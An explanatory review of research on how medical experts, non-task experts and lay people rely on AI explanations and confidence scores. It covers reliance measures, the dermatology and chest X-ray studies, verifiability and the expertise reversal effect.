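# Expert versus novice responses to AI explanations and confidence scores

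## What explanations and confidence scores are, and how reliance on them is measured

AI systems often show a confidence score or an explanation beside their advice to help people decide whether to accept it. A confidence score is the probability that the system assigns to its own answer, and an explanation is anything on the screen that gives a reason for the answer. For example, a family doctor and a person with no medical training might look at the same photograph of a harmless mole. Both see the verdict "melanoma, 83%" and the same few lines about an irregular border and uneven colour. The doctor has seen plenty of harmless moles with irregular borders and may think the explanation gives this one's border too much weight. The lay person may not have known that borders matter until reading the explanation.

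Researchers in medicine, psychology and human-computer interaction have run many experiments on whether experts and novices respond differently to AI explanations and confidence scores. The answer matters because hospitals, lenders and employers that take advice from AI often leave the final decision to a person. As Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, researchers and policymakers have often defended this arrangement by arguing that the person will catch the system's failures. An explanation that helped doctors catch errors but made patients less alert to them would be useful in a product for doctors and dangerous in one for patients.

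### The cues

A confidence score is the simplest cue. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 are right. A person can then trust a 55% answer less than a 95% one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) noted that developers still found it harder to compute reliable scores for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, than for earlier predictive models.

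A heatmap is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the prediction. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, a method that computes the overlay from the last layer of the image model. These show where the evidence was, but the viewer has to work out what about that patch of skin mattered. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) used a similar but tidier explanation, which marked the spot on a chest X-ray where the proposed condition is visible.

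Some systems show similar past cases instead. In the skin study, the software compared a numerical representation of the new photograph with those of the training images and displayed three matches. Two were the closest images with the same skin tone (light or dark), and the third was the closest with the other tone. The software considered only images with the same label as the prediction, so when it misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, it showed three pictures of melanomas.

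A feature list shows the characteristics an answer is based on. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI*, the 2023 melanoma study, the system checks for several melanoma characteristics and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two, so the listed features determine the diagnosis. The clinician sees the list, with the relevant regions outlined on the picture. In other systems, the list ranks the inputs. For example, in *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills showed physicians and medical students which items of patient data had contributed to a recommendation for treating a child's broken forearm.

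Written reasoning is a short argument in ordinary language. In their 2024 experiments, Xu and colleagues produced it with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers gave its label, right or wrong, to GPT-4V with an instruction to explain the reason for it. For one harmless mole labelled "melanoma", the text included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

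Explanations of this kind are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the answer exists. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, contrast them with simple models whose entire workings a developer can show. Showing everything is faithful by definition, but it can overwhelm the reader. A post-hoc explanation is easier to follow because it leaves things out, so it can be poor when the answer is right or persuasive when the answer is wrong. Experimenters studying how people use explanations have to keep track of both cases.

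### Experts, non-task experts and novices

An expert, or task expert, has training and practice in the exact task on which the AI advises. A non-task expert is a professional in the same field without special training in that task. For reading chest X-rays, Gaube and colleagues classed radiologists as task experts and physicians in internal and emergency medicine as non-task experts. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) makes the same distinction and counts surgeons and anaesthesiologists as non-task experts, since they often look at chest X-rays but have relatively little formal training in reading them. A novice has little or no knowledge of the task, and a lay user is a novice with no training in the field.

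By this standard, the family doctor with the photograph of the mole is a non-task expert and a dermatologist would be the expert, although Xu and colleagues call their primary care physicians experts. Usage varies a good deal. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for example, "expert" means anyone who feels expert, with or without credentials.

Few experiments in this area recruit experts, so findings about how people use AI advice are mostly about novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when they should, and found that 20 had recruited lay people or crowd workers. About half of the 22 papers acknowledged this as a limitation.

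### Four outcomes

Advice is either right or wrong, and a person either follows it or rejects it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which requires people to tell the two apart. Someone who follows all advice, a pattern usually called deference, does perfectly when the AI is right and fails every time it is wrong.

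These terms all describe behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues insist on this for over-reliance, and Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A clinician short of time may follow a tool she distrusts, so a questionnaire about trust is a weak guide to how people will respond to a wrong answer.

A final decision alone does not show whether the advice had any influence, which is a weakness of the table. If the AI calls the mole melanoma and a student would have done so anyway, the table records over-reliance even though the advice changed nothing. Most researchers therefore ask for a judgment before showing the advice and compare it with the final one, an arrangement that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance still cannot be inferred from cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the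 start.

Casolin and colleagues describe two rates that researchers compute from these disagreements. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's advice when their first judgment is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first judgment when it is right and the advice is wrong. If a doctor starts out wrong in 20 cases where the AI is right, and switches in 15, her relative AI reliance is 0.75. If she starts out right in 10 cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps her answer in 6, her relative self-reliance is 0.6. A cue can raise one rate and lower the other.

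For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who estimates that a house is worth 200,000, sees an AI estimate of 300,000 and settles on 250,000 has moved halfway toward the advice, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that the person adopted it fully. The measure captures only how far the person moved, so whether a high weight is good depends on whether the advice was good.

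### The usual experiment

In a typical experiment, each participant works through a set of cases, some with wrong advice. The researchers randomly assign people to receive the advice alone or with an explanation, then compare how often each group follows right advice and wrong advice. Xu and colleagues gave every lay participant 12 photographs, with right AI answers for 10 and wrong answers for 2. Each person saw one of four displays: the prediction with its confidence score, or a version with a heatmap, similar images or written reasoning.

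Experiments also differ in when participants see the AI's advice. In the human-first order, a participant records a diagnosis, sees the advice and may then revise. In the AI-first order, the participant sees the advice from the start. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a human-first order, mainly because the newer measures require an initial judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may anchor on their own first guess. If so, laboratory participants may reject advice more often than people at work who see the AI's answer from the start.

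The amount of wrong advice in an experiment limits what it can show. Gaube and colleagues gave their physicians only accurate advice, so their results can show whether marks on an X-ray help people use good advice, but not whether anyone would catch an error. In the lay skin experiment, each person received two wrong answers, which is too few to identify who is good at catching errors, although an average over hundreds of people is informative. Some researchers use no AI at all. In the study by de Vries and colleagues, four medical specialists wrote all of the system's output and put wrong recommendations in 3 of the 12 cases. This lets researchers control the errors, but their choice of how often the "AI" is right can determine whether an explanation appears to help.

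### Why a better score can hide worse checking

Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases with two possible answers each, such as "melanoma" and "harmless", and is right in 80. A novice follows the advice in 90% of the cases where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong. She therefore answers 72 of the 80 cases correctly when the AI is right. When it is wrong, she follows it in 16 of the 20 cases and rejects it in 4, which she gets right because there are only two options. In total, she answers 76 cases correctly.

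A persuasive explanation might lead her to follow 97% of right advice and 95% of wrong advice. The table shows the result and repeats the calculation for an AI that is right in only 60 cases.

| AI right in | Explanation | Right advice followed | Errors caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | No | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 |
| 80 of 100 | Yes | 77.6 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 78.6 |
| 60 of 100 | No | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 62 |
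| 60 of 100 | Yes | 58.2 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 60.2 |

With the better AI the explanation raises her score by 2.6 points while she catches a quarter as many errors. With the weaker AI the identical change in behaviour costs her 1.8 points. In general, if the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and the person follows right advice at rate *a* and wrong advice at rate *b*,

score = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

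The explanation adds 0.07 to *a* and 0.15 to *b*, so it raises the score whenever *p* is above roughly 68%. An experimenter who tested only the better AI and reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanation worked. But the difference between *a* and *b*, which is the evidence that she can tell good advice from bad, has fallen from 10 points to 2.

The overall rate at which people follow advice is also a poor guide to how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The person's accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong answers, but 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

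*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same pattern in a real experiment. Explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped participants spot wrong advice.

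The same results can suggest both over-reliance and under-reliance. The novice with the better AI and no explanation scores 76, but she would have scored 80 by following every answer, so she seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet 16 of her 24 mistakes come from following wrong advice, so she also seems to rely on it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found this contradiction in published work and proposed a way to avoid it. The paper defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person sides with the AI. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's using the information available at the time. The shortfall from that benchmark has two parts. Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from siding with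 it in the wrong cases, however often the person does so. An explanation that merely persuades changes how often people side with the AI, whereas one that they use to check the answer should reduce discrimination loss.

Researchers who compare experts with novices disagree about which of these things happens to whom, and their positions come down to five views.

- Experts check an explanation against what they already know, while novices take it as a reason to believe the answer, which is how Xu and colleagues interpret their skin diagnosis experiments.
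- Explanations help novices and get in experts' way, much as in the expertise reversal effect, the finding that guidance useful to beginners stops helping, or hurts, people who already know the material.
- The main trouble with experts is under-reliance, because they discount AI advice that they would do better to take.
- Expertise gives little protection, and trained professionals follow wrong advice too.
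- Whether people question the tool matters more than whether it gives them an explanation.

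## The view that experts check explanations and novices are reassured by them

This view starts from what each person knows before seeing the explanation. The family doctor with the photograph of the mole forms at least a rough opinion of her own, and she knows which signs should accompany a melanoma. When the screen shows "melanoma" and a line about an irregular border, she can check that reason against what she knows. If the reason is weak, she has grounds to doubt the answer.

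A lay person can look at the border too, but he has no opinion for the explanation to contradict. The explanation gives him both the sign to look for and the conclusion to draw from it, so after reading "irregular border" he looks again, sees some irregularity and takes it as confirmation. Xu and colleagues think written reasoning is especially likely to have this effect. A heatmap needs interpreting and similar photographs need comparing, whereas a few fluent sentences already connect what he sees to a diagnosis. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from his own department, Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), Xu says that a less experienced user may treat the explanation as evidence for the answer.

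If this view is right, an explanation should help experts tell right advice from wrong, and should make novices follow both more often. Experts should also catch fewer of the AI's mistakes if they see its answer before forming their own opinion.

### What a person needs in order to check an answer

The view assumes that an explanation contains something a knowledgeable person can check. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions about individual cases only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that whether they faithfully describe the AI's inner workings matters much less.

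Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less work than finding a path. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are believed to be slow to find but are quick to check. If the drawn path runs through a wall, the explanation is bad, but the AI's answer may still be right because another path may exist.

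Most explanations give people much less help in checking an answer. Fok and Weld describe an AI that wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights the words that most influenced its decision. The highlighted words do praise the special effects, so a reader who checks them finds nothing wrong, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. They call this kind of explanation "plausible but wrong". By contrast, a reader can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. A person may then reject the right answer, and even someone who doesn't still has to solve the problem from scratch.

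Fok and Weld tested the idea against 29 published comparisons, each pairing a study with a task, and looked for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five comparisons where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three the AI's answer and confidence score produced the same benefit without an explanation. The match between verification and better performance is striking, although Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known.

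Whether someone can check an explanation also depends on what they know. Nearly everyone knows enough to follow a path through a maze. Checking a highlighted area on a prostate scan requires knowing where the prostate lies in the image and that darkness can indicate a tumour, an example that Fok and Weld take from Chen and colleagues. They also cite the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who studied when one member of a group can convince the rest of a correct solution. One condition is that members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution. Recognising a solution takes less knowledge than finding one, so an expert doesn't have to be more accurate than the AI to catch some of its mistakes.

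Knowledge also matters after someone has caught a mistake, because they then have to find the right answer themselves. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations are so clear that both always know when it is wrong. Each accepts the AI's right answers and works out the rest alone. Avery's expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, while Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

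Fok and Weld list medical applications among the tasks where the usual explanations don't let users verify the AI's answer. A doctor can dismiss a lung cancer diagnosis if the heatmap marks something outside the lung, but a heatmap in the right place doesn't establish that the diagnosis is correct. On their account, checking an explanation requires knowing the subject, but that knowledge often isn't enough.

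### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested the same people as both experts and novices. They showed 96 English speakers handwritten digits in two scripts. One was the ordinary 0 to 9, which the participants had read since childhood. The other was Kannada, a script from the Indian state of Karnataka that they were unlikely to know. Because each person judged both scripts, differences in intelligence or diligence between experts and novices could not explain the result.

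An image classifier labelled each digit, and the explanation was the three most similar images from its training data. Each person saw 21 items per script, 12 labelled correctly and 9 wrongly. Before each script, the researchers showed participants a typical example of every digit with its label. Participants then rated how much they agreed with each classification on a five-point scale.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
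|---|---|---|
| Right classifications recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong classifications recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average agreement with wrong classifications (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |

Unfamiliarity with the digits reduced people's ability to spot errors much more than their ability to recognise right answers. They didn't compensate by looking longer, and spent about 15 seconds on each error in both scripts. They also rated the explanations beside the errors as about equally helpful, at 3.5 out of 5 for familiar digits and 3.7 for Kannada. Being less able to see that an answer was wrong therefore did not make people less satisfied with the examples supporting it.

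Because every participant saw an explanation for every item, the experiment can't show that familiar judges get more out of the explanations. It shows only that familiarity helps people catch errors when explanations are on the screen. Someone who has read digits all their life can spot a 3 labelled as a 5 with or without similar images beside it. An earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues, which Ford and Keane recount, used only the familiar digits and included people who saw no explanations. Those who saw similar images still recognised the errors but rated them as less incorrect than people who saw none, so even people who knew the material thoroughly were slightly reassured.

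### When people without the knowledge still benefit

If novices are vulnerable because they lack knowledge, giving them some of it should help. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns on investment decisions, in which all the participants were non-experts and the AI assistant sometimes gave bad advice. Participants who also received background information on why particular factors mattered to the decision made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and reported trusting the assistant less. The information was about the subject, so they could use it to question the assistant as well as to understand it.

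Other results fit the view less well. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, whose work Ford and Keane also summarise, found that explanations raised trust in a decision-support system among domain experts but not among non-experts. If explanations simply reassured novices, we would expect the opposite, although these novices may still have followed the advice without trusting the system more.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) is a more direct challenge because it concerns language models and people who knew they could not solve some of the problems. Participants without expertise in the subject rated each problem as one they could answer immediately, might solve given time, or could not solve. On the problems they said they could not solve, they did much better when they saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, or points for and against the answer than when they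 saw the solution alone. If the strict version of the reassurance view were right, explanations should have misled these people most.

Fok and Weld's distinction between solving a problem and recognising a solution is one way to reconcile the results. A person who cannot solve a problem may still notice a gap in a written argument, and a list that includes points against the answer makes this easier. The kind of melanoma explanation that Xu and colleagues used helps a lay person much less, because every line supports the diagnosis and judging those lines takes experience of other moles.

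### The skin diagnosis experiments

The most detailed evidence for the view comes from experiments that Xu and colleagues ran in 2024, posted as a preprint in December 2025, and published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. In the best-known result, lay people gained about 13 points when the AI was right and lost about 21 when it was wrong. These figures are the same in the preprint and in Columbia DBMI's account of the published article.

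The participants were 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. The lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, after a short tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry and irregular borders. The physicians, who had six years of experience on average, had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, including eczema, Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, with autocomplete from a list of 445 diseases. The medical students did the same task as the physicians. The AI was right in 10 of 12 cases for the lay people and in about 9.5 of 12 for the other two groups.

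Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the four displays and to the human-first or AI-first order. People in the AI-first order answered a second time with the advice hidden, so everyone made two decisions about each photograph.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from answers without AI to answers with it. For physicians, it counts only the first diagnosis they listed.

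| Display | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all cases | Physicians, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| With written reasoning | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% overall, but nearly all of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles as harmless, and their accuracy on melanomas barely changed. The displays that raised accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. Compared with the prediction and confidence score alone, written reasoning raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.183 and p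 = 0.108), but the combined 11.3-point increase in the gap between right and wrong advice is (p = 0.032). The evidence is therefore firm that written reasoning made lay people's accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right, but weaker that it made them worse at resisting wrong advice.

Written reasoning still gave lay people the highest overall score because the AI was usually right. If they behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, written reasoning would beat the bare prediction only as long as the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's senior researchers, who similarly attributes the lay people's improvement to their reliance on the models and notes that the team had been able to train very good ones.

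Two further results support the idea that lay people were reassured. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained roughly 9 to 12 points more from written reasoning than from equally poor heatmaps or similar images. When the AI was wrong but the dermatologists rated its explanation highly, lay people lost 12 points more with written reasoning than with a heatmap (p = 0.033). The written explanations rarely mentioned signs that were absent from the photograph, but they described ambiguous features, such as the uneven shape of an abnormal but harmless mole, as if they met the criteria for melanoma.

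Written reasoning also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Part of the reason may be that the researchers instructed GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of and to add nothing else, which they acknowledge may have produced a confident tone. A chatbot that mentioned its doubts might reassure people less.

### How much the physicians had to lose

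Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than about 2 points with any display, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues describe the physicians' medical knowledge as a "cognitive firewall". But the physicians had little accuracy to lose, because their first diagnosis, made before they saw any advice, was right in only 11.5% of cases. Each physician received wrong advice on about 2.5 cases. If these were as hard for them as the rest, a physician had on average 0.29 correct first diagnoses that wrong advice could change, so fewer than one in three had any. The average lay person, with 69.7% accuracy on two cases, had about 1.4.

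Accuracy is also a poor measure of over-reliance when a task has hundreds of possible answers. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same. Lay people chose only between "melanoma" and "harmless", so they were always wrong when they followed wrong advice and right when they rejected it. Xu and colleagues say that the two experiments are not directly comparable. The groups also received different explanations, because the researchers asked GPT-4V to write for lay people in one experiment and for medical professionals in the other.

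The physicians' response to right advice also casts doubt on whether they were checking the explanations. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases, but their first diagnosis after seeing its answer was right in only about 33%. Their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, so many apparently added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. People who discount most advice will resist wrong advice too, whether or not they have examined the reasons for it. The experiment would show that physicians were checking only if they followed right advice much more readily than wrong advice and explanations widened the difference.

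The experiment did not show that explanations helped physicians do this. Physicians gained most from the prediction and confidence score alone and least from written reasoning. Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". This pattern would fit the expertise reversal effect better than the idea that experts make good use of explanations. But the 8.1-point difference between the prediction with confidence score and written reasoning is not statistically significant. The preprint gives p = 0.268 in its text and p = 0.205 in a supplementary table, and the confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written reasoning to a 4.4-point advantage. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order, with only about 19 in each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

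These physicians were not experts in the task, and some evidence suggests that specialists do benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013). The gain was small and uneven, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. The average over all cases also doesn't show whether the explanations helped them reject wrong advice or only accept more of the right advice.

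Physicians' confidence in their own answers is better evidence that they did something useful with the written reasoning. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written reasoning the correlation was 0.49, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.018), and the benefit held when the AI was wrong, whereas lay people's confidence had become a worse guide in those cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about the case. The correlation is based on a few dozen physicians at most, and a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong does not necessarily correct the mistake, but the view does predict this kind of difference between the groups.

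### When the AI's answer comes first

If experts are protected because they compare the AI's explanation with an opinion they already hold, showing them the AI's answer before they form an opinion should weaken the protection. Xu and colleagues tested this by counting "deferential" participants, those who were never right when the AI was wrong.

Among physicians who saw written reasoning, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher in the AI-first order than in the human-first order, the largest increase for any display. After the researchers adjusted for the physicians' backgrounds and other characteristics, the difference was 12.1 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.150). With the prediction and confidence score alone, order made almost no difference. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was an average of 8.4 points higher in the AI-first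 order, which was not significant either.

Order had no detectable effect on accuracy in the second round. The two orders differed by 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians, both well within chance. The results lean the way the view predicts, and most strongly where it predicts the largest effect, among physicians who read a written argument before thinking about the case. But they are too uncertain to establish that forming an opinion first is what protects experts.

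### Physicians and medical students on the same task

Comparing physicians with medical students avoids the biggest problem with comparing physicians with lay people, because physicians and students diagnosed the same kinds of conditions with the same AI and received explanations written for medical professionals. Students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037, confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who said they knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

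This is the strongest surviving evidence, but the measure is crude. A participant who ignored the AI and gave a different wrong diagnosis on every wrong-advice case would still count as deferential. Physicians who knew more dermatology than students would therefore be less likely to get the label, even if the two groups followed the AI equally often. The same problem also affects the study's finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice (among lay people, 65.8% against 72.5%). The definition produces some of that gap, because people who are good at the task are more likely to be right when the AI is wrong.

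Experience was also less consistently related to deference than Columbia DBMI suggests when it says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16.4 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years, but those with 5 to 10 years, or with more than 20, did not differ reliably from the one-to-three-year group. Each additional point on a short test of reflective thinking was associated with a 4.4-point lower chance of being deferential (p < 0.001), a clearer relation than the one between deference and being a physician.

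The student comparison pools all four displays, so it measures responses to AI advice in general. When Xu and colleagues analyzed the displays separately, written reasoning produced the largest share of deferential participants among lay people, and a smaller share than the bare prediction among physicians. Both results fit the view, but neither difference was statistically significant. The evidence that medical training makes people less likely to follow incorrect AI advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that trained people avoid it by checking the AI's explanations.

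## The view that explanations help novices and get in experts' way

If trained people rarely check the AI's reasons, reading them may waste their time. The second, stronger view is that an explanation helps people who lack the knowledge it contains and hinders people who already have it. This idea comes from research on teaching, where psychologists have studied it as the expertise reversal effect since the mid-1990s.

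### Working memory and schemas

Cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously attending to and can keep only a few new items for a short time. Long-term memory has no comparable limit. It stores knowledge in organised structures called schemas, which let a person treat many items as one. Someone who reads English sees "radiologist" as a single word, but someone who has never met the Latin alphabet sees eleven separate shapes and can hardly hold them all in mind.

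Schemas also guide what a person does next. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) explains that students without a schema for a type of problem have to try things more or less at random, which uses up the working memory they need for learning. Good instruction makes up for the missing schema by laying out the steps. Once students have the schema, the instruction repeats what they know, but they still have to match it against their own way of doing things. This effort is called extraneous load, as distinct from intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the material.

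A worked example is a complete solution for a student to study. For the equation 4(x − 3) = 20, it might show multiplying out the bracket to get 4x − 12 = 20, adding 12 to both sides to get 4x = 32, and dividing by 4 to get x = 8. Without the example, a beginner might subtract 4 from both sides, or divide only part of the left side, and spend most of her effort deciding what to try. With it, she can think about why each line follows from the one before. A student who has solved hundreds of these equations sees at once that the bracket must equal 5 and that x is 8. If he has to study the example, he follows a longer route than his own and checks that the two agree, when he would learn more from a harder equation.

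Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003), in *The expertise reversal effect*, reviewed the evidence for this pattern and gave the effect its name.

### The size of the effect in teaching

The table gives some of the results Kalyuga collected, as effect sizes. An effect size of 1 means that the average scores of two groups differ by one standard deviation, which is a large gap. Positive numbers mean that the version with more guidance led to higher scores, and negative numbers mean the opposite.

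| Experiment | More guidance | Less guidance | Beginners | More advanced learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in electrical wiring | Diagram with text inside it | Diagram alone | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Using a database program | Worked examples | Exploring | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| Coordinate geometry | Worked examples | Solving problems | 1.20 | −0.36 |
| Writing programs for relay circuits | Worked examples | Solving problems | 0.90 | 0.23 |

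The wiring experiment followed the same trainees from their first lessons through intensive training, so differences in talent between beginners and advanced learners can't explain the result. At first the trainees learned best from diagrams with text inside them. After the training they did better with the diagrams alone and rated them easier, which supports the idea that the text had become a burden.

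Other reversals are less complete. In the geometry experiment described in *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024), weaker students did significantly better after worked examples, but stronger students did about equally well either way. Kalyuga calls this a partial reversal and reports that it is more common than a full one, in which guidance helps beginners and measurably harms advanced learners. For AI advice, a partial reversal would mean that explanations neither help nor harm experts, while a full reversal would be a reason to stop showing explanations to them.

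A 2025 meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, they found that beginners learned more with high support than with low support (an effect size of 0.505), while advanced learners learned less, by nearly as much (−0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with high support would outscore about 69% of beginners with low support, but the average advanced learner with high support would outscore only about 33% of advanced learners with low support. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

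The gap between the two groups in the meta-analysis is about 0.93. Kalyuga's figure for the earlier experiments, 1.72, is the midpoint between the smallest and largest gaps in the review, so the newer figure is a better guide to a typical study.

Few of these experiments tested explanations as such. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) did, with 93 students who learned about statistical data analysis from a text and a computer program, with or without explanations. The "experts" were students whose introductory text had extra examples and illustrations. The reversal appeared on a test of transfer, where students had to apply what they had learned to something new, but not on a test of retention.

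### Arrows on X-rays

The theory predicts that explanations of AI advice will improve accuracy for people who lack the schema for the task, and will have no effect or reduce accuracy for people who have it. Some clinicians expect the same. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior nurse said of junior staff that "they're the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people". *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, concludes that explanations can improve performance under some conditions, particularly for novices.

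Gaube and colleagues tested the idea on 223 physicians in the United States and Canada, 106 of them radiologists and 117 in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician reviewed eight cases, with a short patient history, a chest X-ray, written findings and a proposed diagnosis. In four cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The researchers told about half the physicians that the advice came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. A senior radiologist on the research team had actually written all the advice, and all of it was correct.

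Gaube and colleagues analysed six of the cases, because one X-ray was normal, with nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another. Arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042). Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.41 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.120).

The view predicts this pattern, but the evidence that the two groups responded differently is weak. The statistical model did not test whether the effect of arrows depended on expertise. The difference between the two groups' gains was 2.25 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points by a rough calculation from the published gains and p-values, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The study also had fewer physicians than the planned 256, which made small differences harder to detect.

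Radiologists also had little room to improve, since they were right in 94.6% of cases when they had arrows and believed the advice came from an AI. Arrows seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case, which more of them got wrong. Gaube and colleagues therefore suspect that radiologists benefit from arrows but that most of the cases were too easy to show it. Their other explanation, which is closer to cognitive load theory, is that the arrow is redundant for a radiologist who has read the written findings and already knows where to look. Nothing in the results suggests that the arrows did harm.

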